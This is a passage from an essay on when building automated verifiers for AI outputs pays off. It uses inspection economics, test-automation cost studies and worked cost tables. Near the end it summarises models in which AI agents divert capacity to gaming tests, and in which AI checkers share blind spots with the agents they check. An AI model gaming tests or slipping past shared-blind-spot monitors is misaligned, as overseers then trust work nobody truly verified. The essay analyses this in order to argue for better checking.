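Meta reports that changes RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that developers reverted them a third as often. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people. This selection can have a large effect. In the paper's example, the risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone has reviewed either. To compare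 RADAR with human reviewers, Meta would have to send a random share of the eligible changes to people and count the incidents in both groups.

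## When building a verifier pays off

A check is worth paying for if the faults it finds would have cost more than the check. Factories use a simple version of this calculation to decide whether to inspect suppliers' parts, and software testers use another version to decide whether to automate a test. A company considering building a verifier needs both, because a verifier costs money to build and a small amount each time it runs.

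### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming described the factory rule in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory should inspect every incoming part if

share of parts that are defective > cost of inspecting one part ÷ cost of missing a defect

and should otherwise inspect none. Suppose an inspection costs $1 and a missed defect costs $50, which puts the threshold at 2%. If 3% of parts are defective, each $1 inspection saves $1.50 on average. Every part is equally likely to be defective, so if inspecting one part pays, inspecting all of them pays, and inspecting only half gives up half the gain.

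One of Deming's examples is a company that tested every integrated circuit for its televisions at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit in a finished set cost $30, so testing them all would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, so testing wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking every transaction saved money because 0.1% of them contained mistakes, which was above the break-even rate of 0.05%.

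The rule has four assumptions:

- The calculation covers only one kind of part.
- The factory tests every finished product before it leaves.
- A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
- Replacement parts are available.

The share of defects must also be stable apart from chance variation, so a factory that follows the rule and stops inspecting still has to check some parts now and then to make sure the supplier's process hasn't changed.

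These assumptions often don't hold for AI outputs. The television company finds a bad circuit at the final test, but a company that pays the wrong supplier may not find out for a year, if at all. A generator's error rate can also change when its developer updates the model or a new kind of invoice arrives.

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess because it is mostly damage to the company's reputation. Baudin's calculations, like Deming's rule, assume a test that is always right. If an inspection finds only 80% of defects, the threshold has to be divided by 0.8. For example, if 10% of a generator's outputs are defective and that inspection costs $10 per output, it pays off when a missed defect costs more than $125, compared with $100 for a perfect inspection.

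Some outputs are also more likely to be wrong than others. If a missed fault costs $200, the same $10 review pays only where more than 6.25% of outputs are wrong. A company whose generator misreads 20% of invoices from new suppliers but 1% of those from regular suppliers might then review only the invoices from new suppliers.

Small samples do little to catch rare faults. Baudin considers a supplier with three defects in its last million parts. A delivery of 1,000 parts then has a 99.6% chance of having no defects, and the factory would have to inspect 260 of them to raise this to 99.7%. However, finding even one defect would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and Baudin would then inspect everything until the supplier fixed the problem. A company could do the same after finding a fault in the output of a generator that is almost never wrong.

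Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Papadakis, who worked in industrial quality control, analysed several cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of them, though, the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop. A company that builds a verifier as a stopgap until its generator improves may likewise need it for longer than planned.

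### How many runs an automated test needs

A person's inspection costs about the same each time, but an automated test costs much more to write than to run. Testers therefore calculate how many runs it takes to recover the extra cost:

break-even number of runs = (cost of automating − cost of preparing a manual test) ÷ (cost of a manual run − cost of an automated run)

If automating a test costs $480, preparing a manual version costs $100, and a run costs $20 by hand and $1 by machine, automation breaks even after (480 − 100) ÷ (20 − 1) = 20 runs.

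This leaves out upkeep. If the test needs a $150 revision after every ten runs, each run costs another $15. The saving per run falls from $19 to $4, and the break-even point rises to 95 runs. If the test needs the same revision after every five runs, it never pays for itself.

*Cost Benefits Analysis of Test Automation* (Hoffman, 1999) describes a team that recorded a tester's actions on the screen and replayed them automatically. Recording a test took about three times as long as running it by hand, and the screens changed so often that a test lasted only 1.2 runs on average, including the one that recorded it. Averaged over those runs, an automated test took about two and a half times as long as a manual one, so the team stopped automating tests this way.

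Rudolf Ramler and Klaus Wolfmaier objected in 2006 that the usual break-even formula ignores opportunity cost, the value of what the team could otherwise have done with the time. Suppose a company has a fixed number of reviewers, and building a verifier takes $20,000 of their time, enough to review 2,000 outputs. If 10% of those outputs were wrong and the reviewers caught 80% of the faults, they would have caught 160. At $200 per fault, those reviews would have been worth $32,000, so that is the true cost of building the verifier. For the same reason, the time the verifier later saves is worth more than what the reviewers are paid for it.

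Their other objection is that the formula treats manual and automated tests as interchangeable. A person who runs a test may notice a misaligned button that nobody thought to check, while a script checks only what its author specified. But only a machine can practically simulate a thousand users at once. Hoffman adds that running an automated test every day isn't five times as valuable as running it by hand once a week, so counting every automated run as a manual run saved exaggerates the benefit.

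### What upkeep cost at Saab and Siemens

*Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* (Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström, 2016) reports measurements of the work needed to maintain automated tests for an air-traffic system at Saab. The scripts find buttons on the screen by their appearance and click them. Saab had let the scripts fall out of date until they no longer ran. A researcher and a Saab employee spent two weeks repairing a representative set and then adapting it to a similar system for another airport.

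Writing a script originally took 252 minutes on average. Repairing one after the long neglect took 110 minutes, but adapting it to the similar system took only 23. The researchers reported these as 61.5% and 17.5% of the development effort. The average times give only 44% and 9%, so the published percentages are probably averages of the ratios for individual scripts. By either measure, frequent small updates took much less effort than a rare large one.

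Alégroth and colleagues then estimated when automation would become cheaper than manual testing:

| Project | Upkeep | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional, 20% of project time spent on testing | Regular | 45 weeks |
| Saab, about 7% spent on manual testing | Regular | 180 weeks |
| Saab, about 7% spent on manual testing | All at once, every 60 weeks | 532 weeks |

Automation takes longest to pay off where there is little manual work to replace. The estimates leave out benefits such as finding faults earlier, and they rest on assumptions that Saab's staff judged reasonable, such as at most two scripts needing attention each week.

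Upkeep was hard to predict. Before the repairs, a researcher estimated the effort for each script from the changes in the written test instructions. These estimates barely correlated with the time the work took (0.17 for the repairs and 0.07 for the adaptation). At Siemens, one of three testers interviewed said that upkeep could take up to 60% of the time spent on automated testing each week. All three would still recommend the tool.

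AI agents can now write and repair tests, so upkeep probably costs less than it did in 2016. But someone still has to make sure that a repaired test accepts correct outputs, which many of the agent-written checks in VerifierBench failed to do.

### A worked example

The following example combines the two calculations for a verifier. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are wrong. A human review costs $10 and misses 20% of faults. The verifier costs $0.50 per run, rejects 5% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones, and people review only what it rejects. The people and the verifier miss faults independently, and each fault that gets through costs *L*. The figures are invented, although $0.50 is within the range Cloudflare paid for automated code reviews.

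Of 1,000 outputs, the verifier rejects 45 correct ones and 80 wrong ones. Reviewing these 125 by hand costs $1,250 and running the verifier costs $500, for a total of $1.75 per output. The verifier accepts 20 wrong outputs, and reviewers mistakenly approve 16 of the 80 wrong ones it rejected, so 36 wrong outputs get through.

| Policy | Cost of checking, per output | Faults that get through, per 1,000 | Total cost per output |
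|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 100 | 0.1*L* |
| People review everything | $10 | 20 | 10 + 0.02*L* |
| Verifier first | $1.75 | 36 | 1.75 + 0.036*L* |

Using the verifier first is the cheapest of the three options when *L* is between about $27 and $516. Below that range, faults cost too little to be worth catching. Above it, the 16 extra faults that get through cost more than the $8,250 saved on checking.

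Near these limits, a small change can alter which policy is best. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In this model, too, a slight change in the worker's or the AI's ability can change which option is best.

Suppose the verifier costs $20,000 to build. If *L* is $200, human review of everything costs $14 per output, while running the verifier first costs $8.95. The verifier saves $5.05 per output and repays its cost after about 3,960 outputs. If *L* is $500, the costs are $20 and $19.75, so the verifier saves only 25 cents per output and takes 80,000 outputs to break even. It pays off fastest when *L* is $125, where reviewing everything and checking nothing cost the same. It then saves $6.25 per output and breaks even after 3,200 outputs.

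### Why high stakes favour people, and then both

When the verifier screens outputs first, people review only the ones it rejects, so a fault gets through if either the verifier or a person misses it. When people review everything, only their own misses matter. High stakes therefore favour having people review everything in this comparison, even though the verifier and the people each miss 20% of faults.

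This changes if the company keeps full human review and adds the verifier. Suppose that whenever the verifier rejects an output that a person approved, a second person reviews it, with the same 20% chance of missing a fault. The second person reviews 61 of every 1,000 outputs, 45 correct and 16 wrong. These reviews add $0.61 per output, bringing the total cost of checking to $11.11 per output. Both the verifier and the first person miss the same 4 faults, and the second person misses about 3 more, so 7.2 faults per 1,000 outputs get through on average.

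| Cost of a missed fault | No check | People only | Verifier first | People and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | $10.40 | $2.47 | $11.25 |
| $200 | $20.00 | $14.00 | $8.95 | $12.55 |
| $500 | $50.00 | $20.00 | $19.75 | $14.71 |
| $5,000 | $500.00 | $110.00 | $181.75 | $47.11 |

Human review alone is now never the cheapest policy. Above about $325, using people and the verifier together is best. At $500, adding the verifier to full human review saves $5.29 per output and repays the $20,000 after about 3,780 outputs, compared with 80,000 if the verifier replaced most human review. At $5,000, repayment takes about 320 outputs. The benefit shrinks if the verifier tends to miss the same faults as people.

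### Volume and a stable specification

A verifier is easiest to justify when it checks many outputs. At an *L* of $200, a company with 5,000 invoices a month would recover the $20,000 within the first month. A law firm that drafts 40 supply contracts a year would take 99 years, even if the other figures were the same. Companies can also share the cost of building a verifier. Peppol publishes its invoice rules as test code, so a company that adopts them doesn't have to write its own.

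The specification also has to stay the same long enough for the verifier to recover its cost. Suppose it changes every 1,000 outputs, and each update costs 17.5% of the original $20,000, the share the researchers estimated for regular upkeep at Saab. Each update then costs $3,500, or $3.50 per output. The saving at an *L* of $200 falls from $5.05 to $1.55 per output, and the break-even volume rises to about 12,900 outputs. If each update cost 61.5% of the original price, the verifier would never pay for itself.

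The HTML5 tests are based on a stable specification. Developers used the same tests for parsers in Python, JavaScript and Swift, because the standard specifies the right result whatever the programming language. The screens in Hoffman's example, by contrast, changed after almost every run.

### A reusable oracle and reliable verdicts

A verifier also needs an oracle that covers many outputs. Carlini could use GCC to check any file in the Linux kernel, so checking another file took only computing time. A judge that relies on reference answers may need a new one for every output. If a person spends $10 writing each reference, the cost of checking in the example rises from $1.75 to $11.75 per output. Having people review everything would then be cheaper at any *L* and would let fewer faults through.

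The false acceptance rate sets the highest stakes at which a verifier can replace most human review. If *a* is this rate and the other figures in the example stay the same, the verifier first beats full human review when

*L* < (8.05 + *a*) ÷ 0.08*a*

These are the ranges in which it also beats having no check:

| False acceptance rate | Cost of a missed fault at which the verifier first is cheaper |
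|---|---|
| 0.2% | $24 to about $50,000 |
| 2% | $25 to about $5,000 |
| 20% | $27 to $516 |
| 54% | $38 to $199 |

FALCON, the staged security checker, reached 0.2% on its test cases. The arithmetic checks on receipts accepted 54% of the wrong extractions from the fine-tuned model. The checks cost almost nothing to run, but could replace most human review only where a wrong record does little harm.

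In the example, people still review 12.5% of outputs, but the share can be much higher. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document task from financial services. The aim was to keep unreviewed errors to at most 1% of the output. When the tool gave only its answers, people had to review everything, because they had no basis for choosing what to skip. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could skip the answers it was most confident about and review the remaining 49%. This met the error target in 17 of 20 tests.

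When the tool checked its own answers, the share fell to 44%, but the target held in only 16 of 20 tests and the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain tool. If people had to review 49% of outputs in the worked example, the verifier would break even after about 14,000 outputs at an *L* of $200, even if it let no more faults through.

All the models copied every field correctly from synthetic fund documents, but when they summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether a statement was correct. Ahuja argues that an AI tool can pay for itself in field extraction even if people review everything, because comparing a field with the page is much quicker than finding it. A tool doesn't pay for itself when checking takes nearly as much thought as doing the work, as with many matters of judgment.

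### The size of an error and the value of a retry

A verifier pays off when errors are harmful enough to justify a check but not so harmful that replacing human reviewers is dangerous. A payment to the wrong supplier that takes $200 of staff time to recover meets both conditions. A misspelt name on an internal list does $5 of harm and isn't worth a check that costs $1.75. If the outputs were drug doses, using the verifier first would let through 36 errors per 1,000, compared with 20 under full human review, so the verifier should work alongside people instead of replacing them. Averages are also a poor guide when a single error could ruin a company, because they treat one loss of $10 million like 10,000 losses of $1,000.

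A verifier is worth more if the generator can try again after a rejection. Suppose each attempt is independent, has a 90% chance of being correct, and costs almost nothing apart from the $0.50 check. If the generator retries until an output passes, it needs 1.14 attempts on average, and 2.3% of the outputs that pass are wrong. The total cost is 0.57 + 0.023*L*. When *L* is $200, that is $5.14, compared with $8.95 when people review the rejections.

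Retries do harm if the generator always fails on the same inputs. Suppose it misreads the same 10% of pages every time but makes a different mistake on each attempt, and each mistake has a 20% chance of passing the verifier. The verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer for each of these pages, after five attempts on average. The company then has as many faults as it would with no check, and it pays 72 cents per output for checking. Limiting the number of attempts and sending the remaining cases to people avoids most of this harm.

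### When skipping the check pays the company but not everyone else

So far, *L* has been the full cost of a fault, but the company may not bear all of it. Suppose a fault costs $200, of which the company pays $20 and its customers bear the rest. Skipping all checks costs the company $2 per output, while running the verifier first would cost it $2.47. Skipping the checks saves the company 47 cents per output but costs its customers $11.52 more than using the verifier would.

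*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this problem. In the model, a company gives a task to AI agents when they can do it for less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are the dangerous ones, because companies can still profit from automating them.

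The cost of checking a task is

wage of an expert × time until the truth is known ÷ the expert's experience

Checking a result can take anywhere from milliseconds, for a compiler error, to years, for an investor's choice of start-up. Experience makes checking less expensive because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, hiring more experienced ones makes checking more expensive.

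The company sets its verification budget to minimise

spending on verification + liability × harm from unverified output

Liability here is the share of the harm that the company has to pay for. The harm grows with the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody can affordably verify, and how far the agents' behaviour departs from what people intended. If liability is close to zero, the company spends as little as possible on verification. Laws or insurance requirements that raise its liability make a larger budget worthwhile. In the example above, the company would start using the verifier if it had to pay about $27 of the $200, or 14%.

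Catalini and colleagues add that one company's verification also helps others, for example by producing tools and knowledge they can use. Each company ignores this benefit when setting its budget, which is another reason to expect too little verification.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) finds that more verification doesn't always make people better off. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners don't want, such as gaming a test, and owners can pay for verification that discourages this. If every company verifies more, the agents do more useful work and companies want to hire more people to work with them. Wages then rise, which makes the agents' useful work less profitable and partly restores their incentive to divert capacity.

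But in Pinter's model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare. The shift reduces diversion, and with it the risk of an economy-wide loss, without reducing useful production. The two models differ on whether more verification is good in itself, but both support spending less on extra AI capacity and more on checking it.

### Whether verification stays tied to human time

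Catalini and colleagues' pessimistic forecast depends on the premise that computing makes production ever cheaper while human time still limits verification. The premise is partly true by definition. In their model, once a check becomes measurable, as with a unit test, it counts as work that machines can do and no longer as verification. Whatever still counts as verification therefore needs a person, but this is little evidence of how much of today's checking will stay in that category.

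Some AI outputs are hard to verify only because nobody has built the tools to check them. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes this point about companies that assemble services from AI agents, and suggests that in such cases the problem should ease as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues also expect better monitoring tools to lower the cost of checking.

Their formula also counts time spent waiting to learn the truth as expert labour. They argue that the expert remains responsible for the outcome throughout. But if a decision takes ten years to prove right or wrong, neither using a machine nor freeing more human time would shorten the wait.

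Catalini and colleagues expect using AI to check AI to become very cheap, but they object that the agent and its checker will share blind spots, so companies will trust work that nobody has really verified. In Murray, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its...*, Catalini describes the result as a false sense of confidence. In their model, they simply assume that the penalty for shared errors is large. Kohli's nine judges had little more than two effective votes, which supports the objection for language models that judge by reading. The objection is much weaker for a proof checker or a comparison with GCC, because neither relies on a language model's judgment.

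Executable checks still require human work, but the amount can depend on the specification rather than the length of the output. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, but people could examine the short statement it had to prove. A longer proof of the same statement would take more computing to check but no more human reading. By contrast, each new contract or research proposal may need its own judgment, in which case human time grows with the number of outputs. That growth is much less likely where one specification covers many outputs.

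People also need enough skill to write specifications and judge difficult cases. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts gain this skill through the routine work that AI is taking over, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is evidence that fewer young people are getting this experience, but it doesn't measure how well future experts will check AI's work. In their model, practice on simulated cases can replace the lost experience if companies or governments pay for enough of it.
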